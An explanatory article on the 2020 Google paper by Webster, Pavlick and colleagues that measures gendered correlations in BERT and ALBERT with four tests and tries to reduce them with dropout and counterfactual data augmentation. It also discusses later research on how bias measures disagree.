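# Ellie Pavlick and Google colleagues on gendered correlations in pretrained language models

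## The paper, its authors and the problem it addressed

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* is an October 2020 paper in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Kellie Webster, Ellie Pavlick and their co-authors at Google measured how strongly two language models, BERT and ALBERT, linked professions and other concepts to one gender. They then tried two ways of weakening these links and used the results to give some general advice on training models.

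The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 12 October 2020 and revised it in March 2021. Two days after the first posting, Webster (2020), in *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, gave a plainer account on Google's research blog. A note on the same post, dated 23 October, announced the release of Zari, a set of BERT and ALBERT models with weaker gendered correlations. No conference or journal version seems to exist. dblp's *Ellie Pavlick*, her entry in a large computer science bibliography, lists this paper only as a preprint in records that run to early 2024, though it pairs many of her other preprints from those years with a conference paper. The abstract on Google's publication page includes a claim that large models have more capacity to encode gendered correlations. This claim is not in the arXiv abstract, and the results in the arXiv text show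 no trend with size.

The first version had eight authors: Webster, Xuezhi Wang, Ian Tenney, Alex Beutel, Emily Pitler, Pavlick, Jilin Chen and Slav Petrov. The revision added a ninth, Ed Chi, whom the others had at first only thanked for discussions. Pavlick is sixth in both versions, but Webster's blog post lists the names in a different order, with her fourth, so we can infer little from her position. The paper doesn't specify who did what, and we have no basis for crediting any part of it to Pavlick alone.

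Pavlick worked for both Brown University and Google at the time. She had joined Brown as an assistant professor of computer science in July 2018, after a year at Google Research in New York, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *New CS professor Pavlick seeks to unite tech, language* (2018). At Brown she founded the Language Understanding and Representation Lab. The biographical note in *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, a July conference tutorial by Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020), lists her as an assistant professor at Brown and a research scientist at Google. She signed the paper on gendered correlations with her Google address.

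### How BERT and ALBERT learn

BERT learns in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the training program hides words in ordinary text and the model predicts them from the words on either side. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody needs to label the text. BERT's text came from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. By making many such predictions, the model develops representations, which are lists of numbers, one for each word in a sentence, that record which things tend to go together. Webster's example of a useful correlation is the one between surgeons and scalpels. The same process can associate "surgeon" more closely with "he" than with "she".

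In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews or answering questions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that this took just one additional output layer, and they set new records on eleven language tasks that way. One pretrained model could therefore serve many applications, and whatever it had learned in pretraining could carry over to all of them. ALBERT is fine-tuned the same way but uses less memory, because its layers share parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

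Most users download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model, rather than pretraining one themselves. How that copy turns out depends partly on the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models. A measurement on a single checkpoint is therefore good evidence about that checkpoint but weaker evidence about the training procedure that produced it. Pavlick and others later addressed this problem in a study called MultiBERTs.

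### What earlier work had found in word embeddings

Researchers knew before BERT that models pick up gender stereotypes from text. Earlier systems used word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector of several hundred numbers, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "king" minus "man" is about the same as "queen" minus "woman".

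Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this arithmetic on an embedding trained on Google News articles and got the answer "homemaker". When they ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he", the most extreme "she" occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most extreme "he" occupations were maestro, skipper and protégé. They also noticed that counting phrases would have missed the pattern and made nursing look like a man's job. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what readers do not expect. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "female", since its training draws on the wider context in which words appear.

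In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan extended the finding beyond gender in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They used a standard model trained on web text to reproduce a range of biases known from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how fast they sort words into categories.

These methods do not transfer directly to BERT. Its vector for "nurse" changes with the sentence, so researchers can't measure a single distance from "nurse" to "he" or "she". Most users also fine-tune the model, so the practical question is whether an association learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning and changes the model's answers.

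### The nurse and the pronoun

Associations between gender and occupation can cause errors in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The nurse told the patient that his shift was over," "his" refers to the nurse, because nurses have shifts and patients do not. A model that has learned to associate nurses with women may link "his" to the patient anyway. If the pronoun were "her", the same association would produce the right answer.

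On a test set in which most of the nurses are women, a model that relies on the stereotype will usually be right, so the accuracy score cannot distinguish it from a model that used the sentence. Webster reported that BERT and ALBERT differed by less than 1% in accuracy on a general coreference test, but by 26% in relative terms in how much they used gendered correlations. Webster objected to predictions that rest mainly on a prior association when the sentence contains the evidence, but did not find it surprising that a general model uses such correlations, since text offers many cues and a model may pick up any of them.

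Pavlick had worked on a closely related problem. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models were taking shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The standard training set encourages this, with 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. To test this, they generated 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which have a different answer from the one the shortcuts give. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though the first sentence contains every word of the second.

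BERT and three older models did well on the ordinary test. On pairs where a shortcut misleads, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, even though another researcher had found that the same BERT model handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling the two apart. Gender, like word overlap here, can be a cue that works often enough in training that nothing discourages a model from using it. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding examples of the difficult kind to the training data made the failures less severe. The Google group later used a somewhat similar remedy, gender-swapped sentences, against gendered correlations.

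*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), with Pavlick as last author, examined models' internal representations using a method called probing. The researchers froze a pretrained model, took its vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, and trained a small classifier to predict some property from those vectors alone, such as whether "it" refers to "Disney". If the classifier succeeds, the vectors must contain that information. On coreference, the larger version of BERT scored 7.4 F1 points higher than ELMo, an older model. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links that are predicted. Webster and colleagues followed this work when they measured general coreference accuracy in 2020.

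A model may not use all the information in its vectors. In the abstract of a talk hosted by ML@GT (2021), Georgia Tech's machine learning centre, Pavlick wrote that probing suggests models hold rich information about linguistic structure, while challenge sets show them failing to use it. Her explanation was that features differ in how accessible they are to the model after pretraining. With gender, the worry is instead that an association is too accessible, but a model could still hold the association without using it, which is a reason to measure both what a model holds and what it uses.

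### Putting a number on a correlation

The 2020 paper measures gendered correlations with both intrinsic measures, which examine the pretrained model itself, and extrinsic measures, which examine its behaviour on a task after further training. The one intrinsic measure, DisCo, counts the words a model supplies significantly more often for one gender. The three extrinsic measures are based on coreference, sentence similarity and the prediction of people's professions from their biographies.

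The coreference and similarity measures give a Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*, and the biography measure gives the slope of a fitted line. The two are easy to confuse. Picture a graph with one dot per profession, where $x$ is the percentage of women in the profession and $y$ is how far the model's output leans towards women. With bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}.$$

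The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the dots fit a straight line. The line's slope is how much $y$ changes for each unit of $x$.

As an invented example, suppose that three professions are 10%, 50% and 90% female, and that a model picks the female reading 49%, 50% and 51% of the time. The dots lie exactly on a line, so *r* is 1, its maximum, but the slope is only 0.025 and the model treats the professions almost alike. A second model that picks the female reading 30%, 70% and 60% of the time has a lower *r*, about 0.72, but a slope fifteen times as steep. A high *r* therefore shows that a model follows the stereotype consistently, but not how strongly. Zero on either measure means there is no linear trend.

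### Why "correlation" and not "bias"

In the paper, "gendered correlation" means any association in a model between gender and another word or concept, a broader sense than the statistic *r*. The authors chose the term over "bias" and "fairness" and cited a survey published a few months earlier, *Language (Technology) is Power*. In it, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and found that the word was used for very different things. Researchers used "racial bias" both for embeddings in which African American names lie nearer to unpleasant words and for toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. Blodgett and colleagues argued that to call something bias is to judge it harmful, and that many of the papers never explained the harm. About a third had no apparent normative concern and often focused on system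 performance instead.

The narrower word "correlation" has advantages. Researchers can measure a correlation without first settling what fairness requires, and they can extend the same tests to other attributes by changing the word lists. The word also avoids overstating the results, since the study used benchmark data and recorded no effects on people.

But using the neutral noun "correlation" still leaves a value judgement to make, because someone has to decide which correlations are "unintended" or "undesired". Some are harmless or simply correct, such as the one between "queen" and "female", which Bolukbasi and colleagues took care to preserve. Blodgett and colleagues already had a category for work of this type, "questionable correlations", and they asked researchers to state explicitly which behaviours are harmful, in what ways and to whom. Webster's blog post provides a little of this.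 It mentions a reduced risk of harm and gives the example of an application that handles texts about male nurses, but it does not explain what happens to the nurse when the model gets the pronoun wrong.

The authors also treat gender as binary. Their tests compare male with female words and names, and their swapped training sentences turn "the man who pioneered the church" into "the woman who pioneered the church". They note that producing "the person who" would require a word list with neutral terms. A developer therefore can't learn from a low score how a model handles people who are neither men nor women, or the singular "they". The survey had identified this problem in coreference systems, citing work on how they reproduce a strict division into two genders.

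### The three recommendations

Webster and colleagues presented gender as a case study, but their advice covers unintended correlations of any kind. They advised developers to test for such correlations as well as for accuracy, because equally accurate models can differ greatly in the correlations they have learned. They also urged caution with training settings that look innocuous, such as the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Finally, they recommended general remedies that are applied once in pretraining and benefit many later tasks.

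## Four measures of gendered correlation and what they showed

The advice to test for correlations as well as accuracy is based on three extrinsic measures (Winogender, STS-B and Bias-in-Bios) and one intrinsic measure (DisCo). Each summarizes a model's answers as a single number, and a number closer to zero means that weaker gendered correlations were detected.

### Winogender: who is "she"?

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced the Winogender sentences in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). They wrote two templates for each of 60 occupations, with the pronoun referring to the person in that occupation in one and to someone else in the other. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late" or "even though she was already dead". The ending determines who "she" is, and changing "she" to "he" should make no difference. Ten people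 judged who the pronoun referred to in each of the 720 finished sentences, and the majority gave the intended answer for all but two.

The Google group froze each pretrained BERT and ALBERT model and trained a small network on top of it to resolve coreference in OntoNotes, a general collection of annotated text. They used Winogender only for testing, recording how likely the resulting model was to link "she" to each profession. The score is the Pearson coefficient *r* between that likelihood and the percentage of women in the profession, according to US labour statistics. If a model relied only on the sentence, it would link "she" to engineers as readily as to nurses, and *r* would be close to zero.

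Two models with the same *r* can still behave quite differently. In the original study, a statistical system and a neural one both had an *r* of 0.31 against the labour statistics, but the statistical system changed its answer with the pronoun's gender in 28% of sentence pairs and the neural system in only 13%. Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can show gender bias in a system but cannot prove its absence.

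### STS-B: is a nurse more like a woman?

In the ordinary STS-B benchmark, a model rates how similar two sentences are. The group adapted it by taking the 276 test sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman", dropping any with further gendered words, and pairing each remaining sentence with versions that name a profession. The model rates "A woman is walking" against "A nurse is walking", and then "A man is walking" against the same sentence. The rating for "woman" minus the rating for "man" is the model's leaning for nurses, so hypothetical ratings of 3.2 and 2.8 would give a leaning of 0.4. The final score is again an *r*, between these leanings and the percentage of women in each profession.

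The STS-B sentences, unlike those in Winogender, contain no evidence about gender, so the group held that the two ratings should be equal. But most American nurses are women, and one could defend a model that treats "a woman" as the slightly better match. A high score on STS-B shows that an association survived fine-tuning and affected the model's output. It doesn't show whether the output was wrong, which is easier to judge for Winogender.

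### Bias-in-Bios: predicting a profession

Bias-in-Bios uses real text, a set of 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from a crawl of the web. Their program looked for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. It used the title as the correct label, which the model had to predict from the rest of the biography.

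For each profession, the true positive rate for women is the share of its women whom the model labels correctly. The gap is this rate minus the rate for men. Suppose that 20% of surgeons are women, and that a model recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones. Women then make up about 16% of the surgeons it finds, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession really has. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that the minority gender's share shrinks in this way whenever that gender also has the lower true positive rate.

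The Google group plotted the gap against the share of women in each profession, which they estimated from the training data. The correlation (*r*) was about 0.7 and did not differ significantly between models, so to compare them the group reported the slope of the fitted line, which shows how large the effect is. At a slope of 0.38, the highest they found in a public model, the gap shifts by about 30 percentage points between a profession that is 10% female and one that is 90% female. At 0.29, the lowest, it shifts by about 23. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measures the size of the effect differently, by adding up the gaps over all professions.

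The models could see names and pronouns in the biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that deleting them weakens the pattern but does not remove it. For their three older kinds of classifier, *r* fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, so other words in a biography must also reveal gender.

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* acknowledges two weaknesses in Bias-in-Bios. The first is that the dataset contains wrong labels, apparently because it was collected automatically, and the group cautioned against reading too much into its scores. The second is that a model with no concept of gender might not score zero, as it would on Winogender, STS-B and DisCo. Biographies may describe men and women in the same job differently, and a model may have to know this to recognise both equally well.

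### DisCo: what the model fills in

The group created DisCo, short for "Discovery of Correlations", which automates a check that developers often do by hand: giving a model sentences with gaps and looking at how it fills them. It uses 14 templates with two slots each, such as "[person] studied [blank] at college" and "[person] likes to [blank]". Several are close variants with "often", "always" or "never" added.

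The Names version fills the person slot with first names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time in US Social Security records. The Terms version uses gendered nouns, as in "the poetess". The model then fills the blank, and the program keeps its three highest-scoring words. For each word, a chi-squared test checks whether the model supplied it at different rates for the two genders.

Here is an invented example. A list has 100 female and 100 male names, and "art" is among the model's top three words for 60 of the female names and 25 of the male ones. If gender made no difference, we would expect 42.5 in each group. Writing $O$ for the observed counts and $E$ for the expected ones,

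$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = 2 \times \frac{17.5^2}{42.5} + 2 \times \frac{17.5^2}{57.5} \approx 25.$$

The second term covers the names for which the model did not supply "art". Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a million tries.

DisCo runs many such tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty would appear significant by chance. The group therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, $\chi^2$ would have to exceed about 16 instead of about 4. "Art" would still count, but a word that the model supplied for 40 female and 25 male names, with a $\chi^2$ of about 5, would not.

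The DisCo score is the number of words that pass, averaged over the templates. A score of 3.7 means about 52 significant words across all 14 templates, counting a word once for each template that produces it. To check the results against chance, the researchers sorted the names and nouns randomly instead of by gender and reran the test. The score was always 0.0 or 0.1, so chance can't explain the scores of 3 or 4 that public models got on Names. Some of the scores on Terms are harder to distinguish from chance, because a score of 0.2 amounts to three words over all 14 templates and the random groups produced as many as two.

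With DisCo, nobody has to decide beforehand which stereotypes to look for. In these models it identified "art" and "music" as gendered subjects of study, and "play", "cook" and "read" as gendered activities. But the score is hard to interpret. A harmless association counts as much as a damaging one, and a word that barely passes the significance test counts as much as one with a huge difference. The score also has no clear maximum, since each name adds three words per template and any of them might be significant. The group therefore offered it as a descriptive value. Scores for Names and Terms also aren't directly comparable, because a longer word list makes the same difference easier to detect.

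### Results on the public models

The group applied all four measures to the public BERT and ALBERT checkpoints. The table gives the results, along with those for two smaller versions of BERT from later in the paper. For the three extrinsic measures, the figures are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winogender (*r*) | STS-B (*r*) | Bias-in-Bios (slope) | DisCo, Names | DisCo, Terms | Coreference accuracy (F1) |
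|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 12 | 0.28 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| ALBERT Large | 18 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| BERT Small | 29 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| BERT Medium | 42 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| BERT Base | 110 | 0.43 ± 0.08 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
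| BERT Large | 334 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Among the Base and Large models, accuracy varied by at most 2 points on any task, while Winogender *r* ranged from 0.28 for ALBERT Base to 0.50 for ALBERT Large. Those two models were equally accurate at coreference, which is the paper's best evidence that accuracy can't replace a test of correlations. The 26% difference that Webster quoted on Google's blog is between ALBERT Large (0.50) and BERT Large (0.37).

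The models' ranking also depends on the measure. ALBERT Large had the highest Winogender score of the four and the lowest score on both versions of DisCo. BERT Large had the lowest scores on STS-B and Bias-in-Bios but the highest on DisCo Terms. A developer who picked a model by any single measure could easily choose one that does poorly on another. The group declined to recommend an architecture.

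Some of these differences are uncertain. On Winogender, BERT Base and BERT Large are within a standard deviation of each other, and the four STS-B scores span only 0.08. All five runs start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they don't show how much the scores would vary with a different random seed in pretraining.

### Does size matter?

The group tested the smaller BERT models because they suspected a small model might rely more on crude cues, but they found no evidence of a systematic trend with size. As BERT grows, its DisCo Terms score rises from 0.2 to 1.0, its Bias-in-Bios slope falls from 0.36 to 0.29, and the other scores go up and down.

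The measures don't agree on whether larger models have stronger gendered correlations. This is hard to reconcile with the claim on Google's page for *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* that large models have more capacity for such correlations. "Capacity" could mean what a model might hold rather than what it does hold, and the jump from ALBERT Base to ALBERT Large on Winogender could be cited in support. But a general claim about size would need the measures to agree, so the statement in the paper itself is safer.

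Later work on other models suggests that the effect of model size depends on the measure. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, compared models of different sizes within three families: RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5. When they had RoBERTa and T5 fill in the pronoun in sentences like "[blank] worked as a nurse", the larger models favoured the stereotypical pronoun more strongly. On Winogender, however, larger models in all three families changed their answer less often when the pronoun's gender changed.

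Tal and colleagues then looked at the mistakes that remained. The pronoun's gender accounted for 20% of all errors in the smallest DeBERTa model and 41% in the largest, where every one of those gender errors followed the stereotype. The largest model was wrong less often, but a larger share of its errors were stereotyped. In T5, the gendered share didn't rise steadily with model size, though the stereotyped share did. The *r* that the Google group used on Winogender can't separate these two effects, because it doesn't measure strength.

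### Word lists and templates

All the measures except Bias-in-Bios depend on sentences and word lists that somebody chose, and changing the wording can change the results. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) reworded Winogender's sentences by replacing words with synonyms and by adding adjectives or short clauses that don't affect the answer. SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, appeared less biased than a small question-answering model called UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when an adjective was added before the occupation.

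Selvam and colleagues found a similar problem with word lists in another test, which used natural language inference. They drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the occupations. The scores of ALBERT and two other models overlapped so much that the models' ranking changed from sample to sample. These experiments didn't use *r*, so we can't tell from them how much the 2020 scores would change, but they show that ranking models on small differences is risky.

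Winogender also contains plain mistakes. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports typing errors and pairs of sentences that differ before the pronoun, when only the ending should differ. In one pair, the counselor speaks to the patient in the first sentence and the patient to the counselor in the second, so a model might get the right answer from word order. The pronoun forms are also unbalanced, with 89 of the 120 templates using forms like "he" and "she" and only 4 using "him" or "her" as an object.

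Gautam and colleagues wrote a larger, corrected set, and all nine systems they tested did worse on it, by 10 points on average, so the original sentences were too easy. They also found that a model's bias can differ between "him" and "his", but the original sentences mostly tested one form of the pronoun. BERT's *r* on the corrected set is unknown and could be higher or lower.

### Do measures of bias agree with each other?

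The disagreement in the Google results was typical. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, surveyed the measures available for models like BERT and tested whether they were compatible. In one experiment, they measured bias in BERT on 20 random subsets of professions, using templates that are supposed to carry no meaning of their own, such as "This is the [blank]". If the templates were neutral, their results should agree on which subsets show more bias. Many results agreed only weakly, and some pairs disagreed outright. Even "There is the [blank]" and "The [blank] is there" gave results that did not agree.

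They nevertheless named DisCo among the intrinsic measures they would use. Many of the alternatives compare a model's internal vectors, so the results depend on which vectors the researcher extracts. DisCo avoids this variation because it uses only the words the model supplies. The argument is sensible, but they did not include DisCo when they correlated the measures' scores, so they had no evidence that it agrees with other measures. DisCo also still depends on the researcher's choice of templates, word lists and cut-off. Delobelle and colleagues describe a later variant that keeps every word with a probability above 10% instead of the top three.

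Their firmer advice was to test models on actual tasks as well. In the conference version, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) reported no tangible evidence that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias, though this part of the study covered only five models. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and similarly found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy data and mismatched definitions. A low DisCo score is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave fairly on a task.

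Tests of gender bias also disagree on models much newer than BERT. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two well-known tests found almost no bias, because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The other eight all detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

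The same model can get very different results on different tests. Mistral Large had the strongest bias of all ten models on WinoBias, a pronoun test much like Winogender, but none on a test that made models choose between two equally good job candidates. The direction of the bias also varied. On average, the models followed male stereotypes when they resolved pronouns or described imaginary people, but favoured women when they chose a candidate.

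One possible explanation is that the models were too similar to rank. Guey and colleagues therefore added six weaker models and repeated six of the tests. Several tests became more consistent with themselves, but they still didn't agree with one another. More likely, the tests measure different things, as Winogender and DisCo seem to. The study was small, with 12 to 40 questions per test, so it could have missed a weak agreement. The researchers also rebuilt every test instead of running the original code, and they didn't include any of the Google group's four measures.

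## Reducing the correlations with dropout and swapped words

The Google group tried two ways of weakening gendered correlations during pretraining. One was to increase dropout, which BERT already used to reduce overfitting. The other was counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. CDA requires a list of words to swap, but dropout can be used without specifying which correlations are unwanted.

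### Dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally use it to reduce overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. They turn it off once training ends.

BERT has dropout in two places. The first is attention, the mechanism by which each word's vector takes in information from the other words in the sentence. For each word $i$, the model gives every word $j$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and adds up their vectors $v_j$ in those proportions. With attention dropout at rate $a$, the sum becomes

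$$o_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{1-a}\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where each $m_{ij}$ is 0 with probability $a$ and 1 otherwise, and dividing by $1-a$ keeps the average unchanged. If $a$ is 0.15, a given link from "nurse" to "she" disappears 15% of the time. The second kind, hidden dropout, has its own rate $h$ and deletes individual numbers from the vectors that pass between layers.

The group hypothesized that attention reinforces associations between words in a sentence, so interrupting it might weaken the gendered ones. To test this, they took the public BERT Large, already trained for a million steps, and trained it for 100,000 more on a random sample of English Wikipedia. They tried 0.10 (the default), 0.15 and 0.20 for the two dropout rates and reported the combination with the lowest correlations, $a$ = 0.15 and $h$ = 0.20. Because both rates changed at once, and the hidden rate rose more,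 we can't tell from this result whether the change to attention reduced the correlations.

The table gives the results from *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* for both methods. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| Measure | BERT Large, public | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT Large, public | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
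| Winogender (*r*) | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| STS-B (*r*) | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Bias-in-Bios (slope) | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| DisCo, Terms | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, Names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
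| Coreference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| STS-B accuracy | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bias-in-Bios accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

(The paper gives the public ALBERT Large slope as 0.36 here and 0.37 in its earlier table.)

In BERT, increasing dropout cut the Winogender *r* from 0.37 to 0.10. It also cut the DisCo score for names from 3.4 to 0.7, which means the number of significant words across the 14 templates fell from about 48 to about 10. Coreference accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.88, no better than BERT Small, which has less than a tenth of the parameters. But BERT Small had an *r* of 0.28, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop to 0.10.

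The group saw no significant loss of accuracy on STS-B, although the average fell from 0.89 to 0.82. The large spread across runs would fit four normal runs near 0.89 and one failed run near 0.54. A developer could discard a failed run, but such a failure suggests that the treated model is harder to fine-tune.

### Swapping the gendered words

CDA got its name from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. For each training example, they added a copy with the gendered words swapped and the correct answer unchanged. If $D$ is a set of inputs $x$ with answers $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new training set is

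$$D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x,y) \in D\}.$$

Word swapping pairs "The doctor ran because he is late" with a copy that uses "she". The pronoun refers to the doctor in both, so the data no longer rewards a model for treating the two sentences differently.

The swap has to follow grammar, since "her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his". Lu and colleagues also did not swap gendered words that referred to a proper noun, so "queen" would not become "king" when it referred to Queen Elizabeth. On one coreference system, CDA reduced their measure of occupational bias by 66%, and accuracy rose slightly. Removing the gender component from the system's word embeddings, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed, reduced that measure by only 32%.

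Pretraining has no separate answers to preserve, so the Google group generated extra text from English Wikipedia by swapping words. The word pairs came from a list by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who had independently found a closely related method. Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive essay from July 2021, illustrates the swap with a line from *Hamlet*. The model trains on both "The lady doth protest too much" and "The gentleman doth protest too much".

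The group tried two forms of CDA. In the one-sided form, they continued training a public model on only the swapped sentences. In the two-sided form, they trained a new model on both the original and swapped sentences. Suppose a text has 100 sentences about surgeons, 90 with "he" and 10 with "she". The two-sided data has 100 of each, but the one-sided data reverses the original imbalance, with 10 "he" sentences and 90 "she" sentences.

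This may be why one-sided CDA tended to over-correct. It shifted the scores further, but *r* and the slope sometimes became negative, meaning the model now linked professions to the opposite gender from before. The results in the table are for the two-sided form.

In BERT, CDA reduced the correlation less than dropout did on Winogender, where *r* fell to 0.25, but far more on STS-B, where *r* fell from 0.56 to 0.06. Accuracy hardly changed. The spread of 0.21 across the five STS-B runs means that some of them probably had a clear correlation in one direction or the other, so a developer who fine-tunes the model once can't count on a value near zero.

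CDA's effect on DisCo scores depended heavily on its word list. The score for gendered nouns, which come from the same list as the swaps, fell from 1.0 to 0.1. The score for first names, which the group hadn't swapped, fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. Google PAIR found the same pattern in individual sentences. The treated BERT gave "she" and "he" equal probability for both nurses and doctors, but its link between masculine names and doctors was only slightly weaker than before.

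### ALBERT and the biographies

The public ALBERT models use no dropout because they have fewer parameters and need less protection against overfitting. The group tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 and reported results for 0.05. Dropout cut the Winogender *r* from 0.50 to 0.21 and lowered accuracy by only 0.01, a smaller loss than in BERT. CDA cut *r* to 0.12 and also did better on STS-B. The group concluded that developers should keep dropout even when standard accuracy tests show no need for it.

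But ALBERT's DisCo scores went up under both methods. For names, the score rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with dropout and to 3.7 with CDA. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have concluded that both methods had made it worse, even though its results on Winogender and STS-B improved. The paper notes the exception for dropout but doesn't explain it.

Neither method improved the Bias-in-Bios result in either model. The group wrote that dropout reduced every ALBERT correlation except DisCo, but the Bias-in-Bios slope stayed at 0.36. The group pointed to the dataset's wrong labels and suggested that a model may need some concept of gender to do well on this test.

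This is plausible, but the group didn't test it. It's also possible that the model learns the pattern from the biographies themselves. They are full of names and pronouns, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of them can learn which names and pronouns go with which profession, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

### Swapping some names and testing others

No word list covers everything, so the group tested whether CDA also affects words outside its list. They continued training a version of BERT Large that distinguishes capital letters, again for 100,000 steps, and replaced only first names beginning with A to M. They made three models this way, one using replacement names of the same gender, one using names of the opposite gender and one using names of a random gender. They then ran DisCo on those names, on names beginning with N to Z and on gendered nouns.

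| DisCo score | Public model | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M (replaced in training) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z (not replaced) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns (not replaced) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the score fell from 2.5 to 2.0 for the unseen names and from 1.1 to 0.8 for nouns. The group took this as a sign that CDA removes the context's associations with "some *concept* of gender" and not just with particular words.

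The evidence for this is weak. A fall of 0.5 is about seven words over 14 templates, and the paper gives only one score per model, which doesn't show how much the score would vary on a repeat. Same-gender replacement, which doesn't change the gender of any sentence, moved the two unseen scores by 0.1 and 0.2 in the wrong direction, and an effect of 0.5 is not much larger than that.

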